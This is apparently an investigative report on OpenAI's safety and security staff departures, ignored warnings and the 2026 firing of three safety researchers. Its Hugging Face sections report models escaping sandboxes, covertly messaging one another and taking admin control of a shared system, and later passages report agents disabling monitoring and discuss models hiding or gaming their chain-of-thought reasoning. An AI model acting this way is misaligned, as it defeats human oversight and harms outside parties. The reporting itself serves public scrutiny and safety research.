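The stated reason was streamlining, and The Next Web linked the reorganisation to the planned stock-market listing. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and focus on the core business, and the company had already closed Sora, its video app. By November, OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026). OpenAI may have reorganised the team partly to suit a listing timetable it later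 abandoned.

The Next Web also noted that OpenAI split the team at the end of July and then, in early August, slowed its work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. The team had existed to inform this kind of decision. So the company could still restrain itself after the split. But it hasn't said who made the decision, and the staff who tested Astra may have done some of that work before the team was divided.

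### David Robinson

Robinson led OpenAI's work on safety transparency. According to Infobae, he was in charge of writing the safety reports the company publishes with its major releases. He resigned in early October 2026 and explained why in an Atlantic article titled "I left OpenAI because its culture is broken" (translated from Infobae's Spanish).

Robinson argued that before anyone builds systems far more capable than today's, scientists need to find ways to guarantee that those systems will make safe decisions, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. The headline, which means "Head of OpenAI's safety department has left the company", is wrong because Jain was head of safety and Robinson had a narrower job.

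The difference affects how much weight his testimony deserves. A head of safety takes part in launch decisions and can say whether management ignored a warning. The person in charge of the safety reports has less power but can compare the test results with what the company published. If Robinson gave an example of a finding that OpenAI left out or toned down, it would therefore be strong evidence. His general criticism of the culture is weaker evidence, though he gave up his job to make it.

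OpenAI had already conceded part of his argument. In September, a company representative attributed the year's incidents to too few measures for detecting misaligned behaviour and to models advancing faster than expected, Kommersant reports.

Madry announced his return to OpenAI within three weeks of Robinson's resignation, and for a similar reason. Both thought that AI was advancing quickly and that the safety problems needed much more attention. A count of arrivals and departures would not show how much they agreed.

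### Whether safety should report to research

According to Zeff, Chen wrote in his July memo that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had greatly shortened its release cycles. Chen said that, as a result, the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He argued that safety staff who were part of research would influence models earlier.

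There is a reasonable argument for having safety researchers work alongside the training team. Suppose a lab spends four months training a model and leaves two weeks for safety tests before the launch. A separate safety team that first sees the model in those two weeks may discover that it deceives its users. By then the lab can delay the launch, add a filter that catches some of the deception, or release the model as it is. A safety researcher on the training team might have noticed the problem in the second month, when it was easier to change the training.

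OpenAI had a similar problem that week. It released GPT-5.6 and said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. A team that only arrives at the end can report such behaviour but has little time to act on it.

But safety staff can join a project early without answering to the person who runs it. A lab could put safety researchers on every training team and still have them report to a separate head, who would set their pay, promote them and settle their disputes.

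The reporting line matters most when research and safety disagree. If neither gives way, the dispute goes to the chief executive in most cases, unless the two teams share a lower-level boss who can settle it. Glaese may settle such disputes well, and probably faster, but Altman and the board may never learn about them and so couldn't review her decisions. Critics of the merger also say that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product, according to The Next Web.

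Chen's argument also takes the speed of releases for granted. If faster releases make it harder to coordinate safety work, the company can reorganise the safety teams or release models less often. A safety lead with direct access to the chief executive can argue for slowing down more easily than one whose boss is also responsible for research.

Events since July give each side some support. Under the merged structure, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Glaese told staff that their work would have to wait until it met the new requirements. This fits Chen's view that an executive with authority over both functions can act quickly on a safety problem. But the pause came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, while regulators and reporters were watching. Almost any structure would probably have led to a pause then. A delay that nobody outside OpenAI was demanding would be much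 better evidence for Chen's view.

In November 2026, OpenAI similarly dismantled its robotics team, putting robotics research under Chen and the applied work under Brockman. The company said this would speed up progress, Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Moving specialists into larger groups therefore looks like a general habit of OpenAI's management rather than a plan aimed at safety. The effects differ, though, because the robotics team's job was to build things, so merging it with other builders didn't remove a check on anyone.

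OpenAI has since brought in some scrutiny that doesn't depend on Chen or Glaese. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Zvi Mowshowitz, thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.

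Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

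These assessors can restore some of the independence lost in the merger, because their careers don't depend on Glaese and they can point out problems her organisation has missed or played down. But they stay for a few months and cover particular questions, whereas a senior safety lead can object to a model before training starts and follow up on the objection a year later.

### Removals with and without a warning

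OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and three safety researchers in autumn 2026, but none of them held a lead post. Excluding them leaves four removals of leads. Two of these, Beiermeister's and Achiam's, followed objections that are on the public record, and only Beiermeister's objections concerned a product.

Madry and Scandinaro may also have raised objections that never became public, because OpenAI keeps most of what a head of preparedness reports confidential. If one of Madry's reports turned out to contain a blunt objection to a launch in the summer of 2024, his case would look quite different. Such documents could come out in court. The week OpenAI announced its outside assessors, California's attorney general sued the company for allegedly failing to contain its experimental models, TheWrap reports. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

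| Kind of departure | Lead and post | Warning beforehand | OpenAI's account | What replaced the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal after a documented warning | Ryan Beiermeister, product policy (reported February 2026) | Opposed an adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about child-exploitation safeguards | An allegation about her conduct, which she denied; no connection with her concerns | Not known |
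| Removal after a documented warning | Joshua Achiam, Mission Alignment (February 2026) | Publicly criticised OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics (October 2025) | Team members had moved to other roles | No successor team; Achiam became chief futurist and left in July |
| Removal without a documented warning | Aleksander Madry, preparedness (July 2024) | None public | He would still do core safety work in his new role | Candela led the team, and Patwardhan ran it day to day |
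| Removal without a documented warning | Dylan Scandinaro, preparedness (July 2026) | None public | Denies disbanding the team | Separate leads for each risk, reporting to Jain |
| Resignation or own choice | Jan Leike, Superalignment (May 2024) | A long disagreement over priorities, public only when he left | Altman agreed that there was more to do | OpenAI disbanded the team; Schulman took over alignment research |
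| Resignation or own choice | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, preparedness (reported April 2025) | None public | He was working on things that excited him | The Safety Advisory Group and several teams shared the work |
| Resignation or own choice | Johannes Heidecke, Safety Systems (July 2026) | None public | Closer integration of safety with research | Jain, reporting to Glaese |
| Resignation or own choice | David Robinson, safety transparency (October 2026) | None public before he resigned | Not known | Not known |

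## Security warnings at OpenAI and what followed them

There is much stronger evidence that employees warned OpenAI about security than that anyone lost a job for doing so. Reporters have read some of the emails that employees sent to executives, and the company has admitted missing signs of trouble before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he lost his job over a warning, but he was a researcher rather than a manager, and OpenAI denies his claim.

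### Aschenbrenner's memo to the board

Aschenbrenner was an early member of the Superalignment team. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to three people who spoke to Reuters for a November 2026 report carried by NDTV. He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had considered OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the key ideas behind the models.

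By his account, he first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior people, most of whom called it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because directors had begun pressing them about security. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for going to the board, and that someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. He admits he was probably annoying at times and could have been more diplomatic.

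If the memo did lead directors to ask questions, escalation worked as intended. Patel suggested, as a possible defence of the company, that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. Companies can reasonably want staff to try their managers first, but Aschenbrenner says he had already shown the memo to senior people.

OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in the spring of 2024 for allegedly leaking information, The Information reported that April, though it was not clear what either had leaked. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 of a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

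Aschenbrenner says his supposed leak was a document of his own ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comment after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed the company to say what was confidential, it cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was harmless because OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon for the Superalignment team. He also says staff shared safety ideas with outsiders all the time.

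By his account, the company also accused him of being unforthcoming about who had received the document and objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders. Before the dismissal, a lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had done when the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. The Information reported that he was also an ally of Sutskever. OpenAI may therefore have dismissed him for the leak, the memo or his part in the boardroom fight, and it could easily have had more than one of these reasons.

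He says OpenAI explicitly told him that the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried in The Star.

Both accounts may be true. Many employers give a warning for a first offence and dismiss for a second. If OpenAI treated the memo as the first offence and the leak as the second, then the leak led to his dismissal, but he would have kept his job if he hadn't written the memo. That would mean OpenAI had punished an employee for writing to its own directors, which is a governance problem even if the leak was real. In the statement in The Star, the spokesperson didn't address the reprimand.

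A copy of the warning from human resources would settle much of this. Izmailov's case might also help, because if he leaked something similar and never wrote to the board, OpenAI was probably punishing leaks. But the details of his case aren't public, and he had also spent time on the safety team, so a critic could see both dismissals as part of the same purge.

Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth close to $1 million rather than sign a restrictive exit agreement. This makes it more likely that he believes his own account, though he could still be wrong about the company's motives.

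The dates in the accounts don't fit together well. The Star's report places the memo after a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology. Executives told staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. According to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023, raising questions about foreign actors*, OpenAI said it had told its board about the breach before Aschenbrenner joined. A footnote to the interview on Patel's website says that a previously linked item was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. He may have meant a different, undisclosed incident. If he meant the early 2023 breach, the board already knew about it and his memo told the directors less than he supposed. OpenAI could have reprimanded him in either case.

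### Years of complaints about internal access

Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The employees were worried about how much ordinary staff could see. OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack.

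Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes. Employees often altered these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security flaws.

OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither the model weights nor all of the company's code. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. The three people were describing earlier practice, so OpenAI's answer doesn't contradict them.

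The company also said that the 2023 hacker had reached only Slack channels open to all staff. The hacker still obtained details of how OpenAI's technology worked, so those channels held material worth stealing, much as the complaining employees had said.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He is also accused in a court filing of using an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The charges are unproven. Several former employees told Reuters they weren't surprised, though that is easy to feel in hindsight. Tighter control of the code would not have kept a recorder out of a meeting room, but the alleged use of the AI tool is closer to what staff had complained about, since such a tool can search in minutes what would take a person weeks to read.

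OpenAI had reasons for being so open. Much of the field grew out of universities, and researchers like to work where they can discuss one another's projects. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. An executive might agree and still defend the choice, since a lab that falls behind also loses influence over how others build AI.

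The five sources were anonymous, and if they are friends or former teammates, their agreement is weaker evidence. But they described arrangements that OpenAI could check, and the company mainly responded that the most sensitive material was elsewhere. Outsiders know much less about the meetings with top leaders and directors. Reuters doesn't name the managers who heard the complaints or describe what the board did about them.

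### Two emails and a release date

More specific warnings came in 2026. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned top executives by email, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

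The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards, according to the article in DT Next. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months and asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers dismissed these questions or acted too slowly each time.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security practices. In the reply the newspaper reports, he doesn't dispute that the emails exist or what the executives wrote back.

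The reporters read the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees gave a warning and that executives put the schedule first. The claim that nothing changed as a result is less certain, because it comes from the employees, who may not have known about every protocol on other teams. The article doesn't name the executives or give exact dates, and people with a grievance may have chosen which messages to show. The New York Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

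The executives' answer is also less damning than it sounds, because a lab tests models partly to find out whether they are dangerous and so can have good safety reasons for wanting the results soon. But the employees were asking for better monitoring of the tests, which OpenAI could have provided without cancelling any. The monitoring would probably have taken some time and computing power.

Outside researchers, who had no OpenAI jobs to lose, had similar experiences. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history. The report sat in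 the official system until Patrick Wardle, one of the foundation's analysts, wrote to Stuckey and to friends at OpenAI, who responded. The formal channel seems to have been the problem in that case, since Stuckey helped once the warning reached him.

### The signs OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The models escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for ways to solve their test problems. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

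OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw a model using a shared system as a message board, where models could leave notes for one another, and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

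On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that the models had taken administrator-level control of the shared system. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the hacking tests two days later. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

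This resembles the earlier example of the researcher and the stray password. Each time people saw something odd, they either judged it tolerable or didn't fully explain its significance to those who could have acted on it. The 27 June decision looks bad now, but whether it was careless at the time depends partly on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

OpenAI published two accounts of the Hugging Face incident on the same day in August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for general readers, it wrote that they "should have", and admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs had contributed to the attack. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, concluded that the company had missed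 some signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

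OpenAI now requires this monitoring when it tests its most capable models with access to tools. It is also writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Emails, unnamed sources and the company's own report

OpenAI's account of the attack is the strongest evidence of these failures, because a company has little reason to invent mistakes that embarrass it. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, separately examined the models' behaviour. But OpenAI chose what its report would cover and concentrated on technical lessons, so the report is much more useful for learning what the models did and when staff noticed than for learning what executives knew before the tests began.

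In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, Rep. Casar's office lists further gaps. It says that no OpenAI document has confirmed or denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests. If someone did switch monitoring off, that would be worse than never extending it to those tests, because someone would have chosen to do without a working safeguard.

The emails help fill the gap in what is known about executives, and OpenAI's report makes them more believable. The two employees complained that the company wasn't monitoring tests properly, and OpenAI later admitted that its main monitoring software had not been running on the tests that led to the attack. The company and the employees had opposite reasons to distort the story, but they agree that monitoring was weak.

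However, they may not have been talking about the same tests. OpenAI says the model most responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that it never planned to release, so a release date can't directly explain why nobody was monitoring that model closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release, played a smaller part. The emails show that executives knew of a general weakness in monitoring, but not that anyone rejected a warning that would have prevented the attack.

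The emails and the report also describe different failures. In OpenAI's account, staff saw the signs but the leaders running the response did not understand them, whereas the emails describe executives who received the warning and put the release date first. Clearer escalation rules could help staff get a warning to the right leader, but they would do little to stop an executive who has read the warning and wants to launch anyway. The 30-minute rule could help in both situations, because responders are expected to act without first persuading anyone that the delay is worth it. But it covers only the most severe alerts, and an employee's email about poor monitoring would not trigger one.

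The people who spoke to Reuters are the weakest source on any single event, but their accounts cover the longest period. One ignored email could be a single bad decision, but four years of complaints are harder to explain that way, provided the sources are describing them fairly.

### Who runs security now

Matt Knight, who joined OpenAI in 2020 as its first security employee, announced his resignation on 26 January 2026. He had recently launched Aardvark, a project that uses AI to strengthen software security, and said the timing felt right, according to Storyboard18. He wrote warmly about the security team and did not mention a disagreement. Altman thanked him publicly. Nothing public suggests that he was pushed out or left over a warning.

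Stuckey had been OpenAI's chief information security officer since he joined in October 2024, although Storyboard18 says Knight held that title when he resigned. Knight's exit may therefore have changed little about who was responsible for protecting OpenAI's systems.

Employees told the New York Times that Stuckey and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not closely involved. Stuckey may have argued for tighter controls in private, but in the public accounts he is one of the senior people others were trying to convince. His case therefore does not clearly fit the usual pattern of a security lead whose bosses ignore him. He was still in his post in November.

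By then Sottiaux, the product executive, was running the effort to secure OpenAI's internal systems. Reuters' sources describe the effort as a response to the company's security problems, but none connects it to Aschenbrenner's memo, the two emails or any other specific warning. He moved production engineers onto the work in August, the month after the attack. The timing suggests that the attack led OpenAI to commit more people than years of complaints had. Employees who had already described the weak points may still have made it clearer what needed fixing.

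No source reports that Sottiaux's effort reduced Stuckey's authority. It could have given him the engineers he had always wanted, or left him with a title while someone else set the priorities. Knowing whether Stuckey can overrule Sottiaux when a security fix would delay a product would help show which happened.

In early November, after Reuters had asked for comment on its story, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint". It said it would work with Cathedral Systems, a start-up that had said days earlier that it had hacked into Anthropic. OpenAI, which had paid Wardle's group $500 for the flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history, also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws to as much as $172,000, according to the announcement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*.

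## The 2026 dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on the safety of its models. None of them was a safety lead. Korbak and Balesni were researchers, and most reports call Wang a researcher too, although *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes her as a program manager, a job that usually involves coordinating projects rather than running a department.

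But leads depend on people like these for their warnings, and both sides have argued this dispute in public in unusual detail.

### From the Hugging Face inquiry to the dismissals

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI, examine what the models had done. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices. Their report came out in late August. METR also contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help it read the logs.

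People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. According to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, the vice president over research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

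On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October.

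On 8 October the three published a four-page letter and explained themselves on X. One of OpenAI's leaders had answered the letter in a memo to staff the day before. On 9 October the company published a longer reply, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full.

### Monitorability

Much of the argument was about monitorability, which is how easily people or other programs can read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For example, a model asked to make a program run faster might write that it would be easier to tamper with the clock that times the program. Anyone reading the chain of thought would catch the cheating, which someone who saw only the excellent time would miss. OpenAI's researchers read chains of thought to find out how the Hugging Face attack had happened.

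*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gave two reasons why monitoring works. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, can't solve hard problems without writing down intermediate steps. Models are also bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

He listed four things that could spoil this. A model's reasoning might drift away from readable English. A model trained not to write suspicious things might learn to write innocent notes while behaving as before. Other kinds of training might have the same effect by accident. And new designs might let models reason in internal numbers instead of words. In 2026 the three concentrated on the last of these.

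Their general view had support at OpenAI. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety, and its co-authors included Wang, Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, recommended in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers measure monitorability and consider it when they build and release models.

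But it is much easier for a company to agree that monitorability matters than to give up a technique to preserve it. In August, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that would stop people from reading a model's reasoning. He says he discussed this with a board member and a senior executive. If a new design made models much more capable, a company that kept such an agreement could fall behind one that didn't.

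In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its most advanced models monitorable, honour its pledge to bring in outside auditors, and let staff talk openly with outside safety researchers under clear rules. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, adding that monitorability needed "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". That leaves open what OpenAI would do if a rival refused. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the answer but pointed out that OpenAI would have said the same thing whether or not it was sincere.

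Later findings support the researchers' concern, though they have no bearing on why OpenAI fired them. In its November lawsuit against OpenAI, California noted that the company had found agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) suppressing alerts and disabling monitoring inside its systems. The company had also published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

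### The two accounts

The researchers described their dismissals in the letter, in their posts and to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI replied in its own statements and to reporters, including those at Fortune and NPR. KJZZ published the NPR story as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

| Point | The researchers | OpenAI | Records that could help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
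| Why Korbak lost his job | OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR; he believes it was his warnings about monitorability | He broke rules on sensitive information | Notes of the dismissal meeting |
| Why Balesni lost his job | OpenAI said he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and implied that he had leaked secrets | He broke rules on sensitive information | Notes of the meeting; the permission he says he had to talk to Greenblatt |
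| Why Wang lost her job | OpenAI said she had repeatedly opened an executive's email; she says she opened a sensitive one by mistake | She broke rules on sensitive information, but the access itself was not the problem | Email logs; her report of the mistake |
| Reasons in writing | They received none | It has not said publicly that it gave any | A dismissal letter, if there is one |
| What information they mishandled | They shared nothing confidential and were not the source of the Astra story | It has not said; it alleges several violations, some unrelated to outside evaluators | The findings of the internal investigation |
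| Contact with METR | It was Korbak's job | It put Korbak on the team working with METR and does not link the dismissals to that contact | The terms of METR's inquiry and messages about them |
| Use of Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason | The rules in force that summer |

Neither side disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, that he and Balesni used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt, or that Wang opened an email that wasn't meant for her. OpenAI also accepts that the three had raised safety concerns, and praised them for it. The main disagreement is over whether they did something worse that neither side has described in public. OpenAI says there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the three discussed in their letter.

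OpenAI clearly approved of METR's inquiry in general. In August, it cited the METR and Redwood findings in its answer to questions from Congress, according to a later letter from Rep. Casar's office. But permission to work with an outside group doesn't cover every subject or channel. For example, a bank employee whose job is to deal with auditors can still break the rules by texting them customer records from a personal phone.

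The limits were harder to see with Greenblatt because he was helping METR with its inquiry and had also drafted his own proposal against opaque designs, which Balesni had shared on OpenAI's Slack. A message to him could have been part of the inquiry, part of a campaign, or both. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own proposal. The three wrote in the letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If they did, some of those board members and executives should have emails that confirm it.

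Wang's case is the hardest to explain. She says the company gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and never removed it, although she asked it to nearly a year before the dismissal. She also says she reported the mistaken click immediately and shared the contents with no one. If OpenAI didn't object to the access, it must have objected to something else, perhaps to what it thought she did with the information. Logs could show how many messages she opened, but not what she might have told anyone in person.

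The deleted Signal messages, which may be unrecoverable, could have cleared Korbak and Balesni or confirmed the company's suspicions. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

### Was the stated reason a pretext?

The timing fits both accounts. All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development for some time, so a dismissal at almost any point would have followed such criticism. Mowshowitz quotes Korbak as writing, while still at OpenAI, that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. The leak better explains why the company acted when it did, because the article, the investigation and the dismissals followed one another within about a month.

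However, the three had been warning about the subject of the leaked story, which made them both natural suspects and inconvenient critics. METR's report had also just caused an uproar over OpenAI's safety, so an executive who resented the people who helped METR would have had a motive to dismiss them at about the same time.

OpenAI does worst on specificity. Almost two months after the dismissals, it still hadn't said publicly what information the three mishandled. It may have come closest on 1 October, when, according to Infobae (2026), it said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how people with access to restricted data handled its research. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a reasonable policy towards the public but a weaker reason for withholding the details from the people concerned, and Balesni has invited OpenAI to write to them directly.

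OpenAI may have stayed silent for legal reasons, because a written explanation can become evidence if a former employee sues. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI also learned from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the company look worse by repeating the explicit reason he says it gave him. Vagueness is some evidence of a pretext, but a company with good grounds and cautious lawyers might be just as vague.

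OpenAI's account of the dismissals has been only partly consistent. Its central charge, that the three mishandled sensitive information, has not changed since 1 October, but it is broad and hard to match with what the researchers say they heard. Korbak says OpenAI blamed his communication with METR, yet OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. OpenAI's answer about Wang's email access raises the same difficulty. These differences are between OpenAI's public statements and the researchers' memories of private meetings, and either could be wrong.

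Korbak's account has also changed slightly. On 8 October he wrote that OpenAI had given him no details of what he had said or done. Later that month he and Balesni told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages. He may have meant in his first post that nobody had pointed to a particular message, but the post still left out a detail that helps the company's case.

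OpenAI's treatment of comparable employees could be the most useful test, but little about it is public. If an engineer outside the safety teams discussed work on Signal with someone at another organisation and got only a warning, the dismissals would look much more like retaliation, as in the EEOC's example of the shift swap. OpenAI called in other people during the investigation, but it hasn't said what it found on them or whether they kept their jobs.

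The choice of whom to investigate also matters. If many employees use Signal and the security team mostly reads safety researchers' phones, it will mostly catch safety researchers, even if it applies the rule fairly to everyone it catches. OpenAI suspected Greenblatt of passing on the leak, so it could reasonably have started with people who knew him, which would also have led it mainly to safety staff.

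The available comparisons slightly favour OpenAI. It had previously fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over suspected leaks, although both had also worked on safety. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for slower development, as Wang did, and there are no reports of OpenAI dismissing people just for signing. A fair comparison would also need cases from the same few months, because OpenAI began tightening its security in August and may have become stricter with everyone.

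In its statement, OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. By that standard, it should not have dismissed Wang for the conduct she describes. Either OpenAI believes her account is incomplete or it didn't apply its own standard.

The three dismissals also count as little more than one piece of evidence, because they came out of one investigation. Outsiders have good reason, from what is public, to suspect a pretext, but not enough to conclude there was one. OpenAI has not shown that the three did anything seriously wrong, and the researchers have not explained why a company that tolerated months of open criticism would suddenly punish them for it.

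### Congress, California and the board

The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. By late November there was no public sign that the committee had examined the dismissals, or that any of the three had sued.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked in a letter of 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and urged Sam Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November, but individual members can't force a company to respond, and no reply had become public by late that month.

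California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does have legal powers, but he has used them to investigate matters other than the dismissals. In early October he ordered OpenAI to provide information about its cyber incidents and the risks from its models, according to Ynet. He had announced the order by 2 October, the day after the dismissals became public, so he probably hadn't drafted it in response to them. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is about risks to consumers, not the dismissals.

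On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports he is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation. None of the reported claims is for retaliation. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

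The lawsuit may still reveal evidence about the dismissals. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of "safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). To support that claim, his lawyers may ask for internal warnings about monitoring, along with management's replies. These could include messages from Korbak or Balesni. The lawyers would have less reason to ask for Wang's email logs.

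### METR's access and the effect on staff

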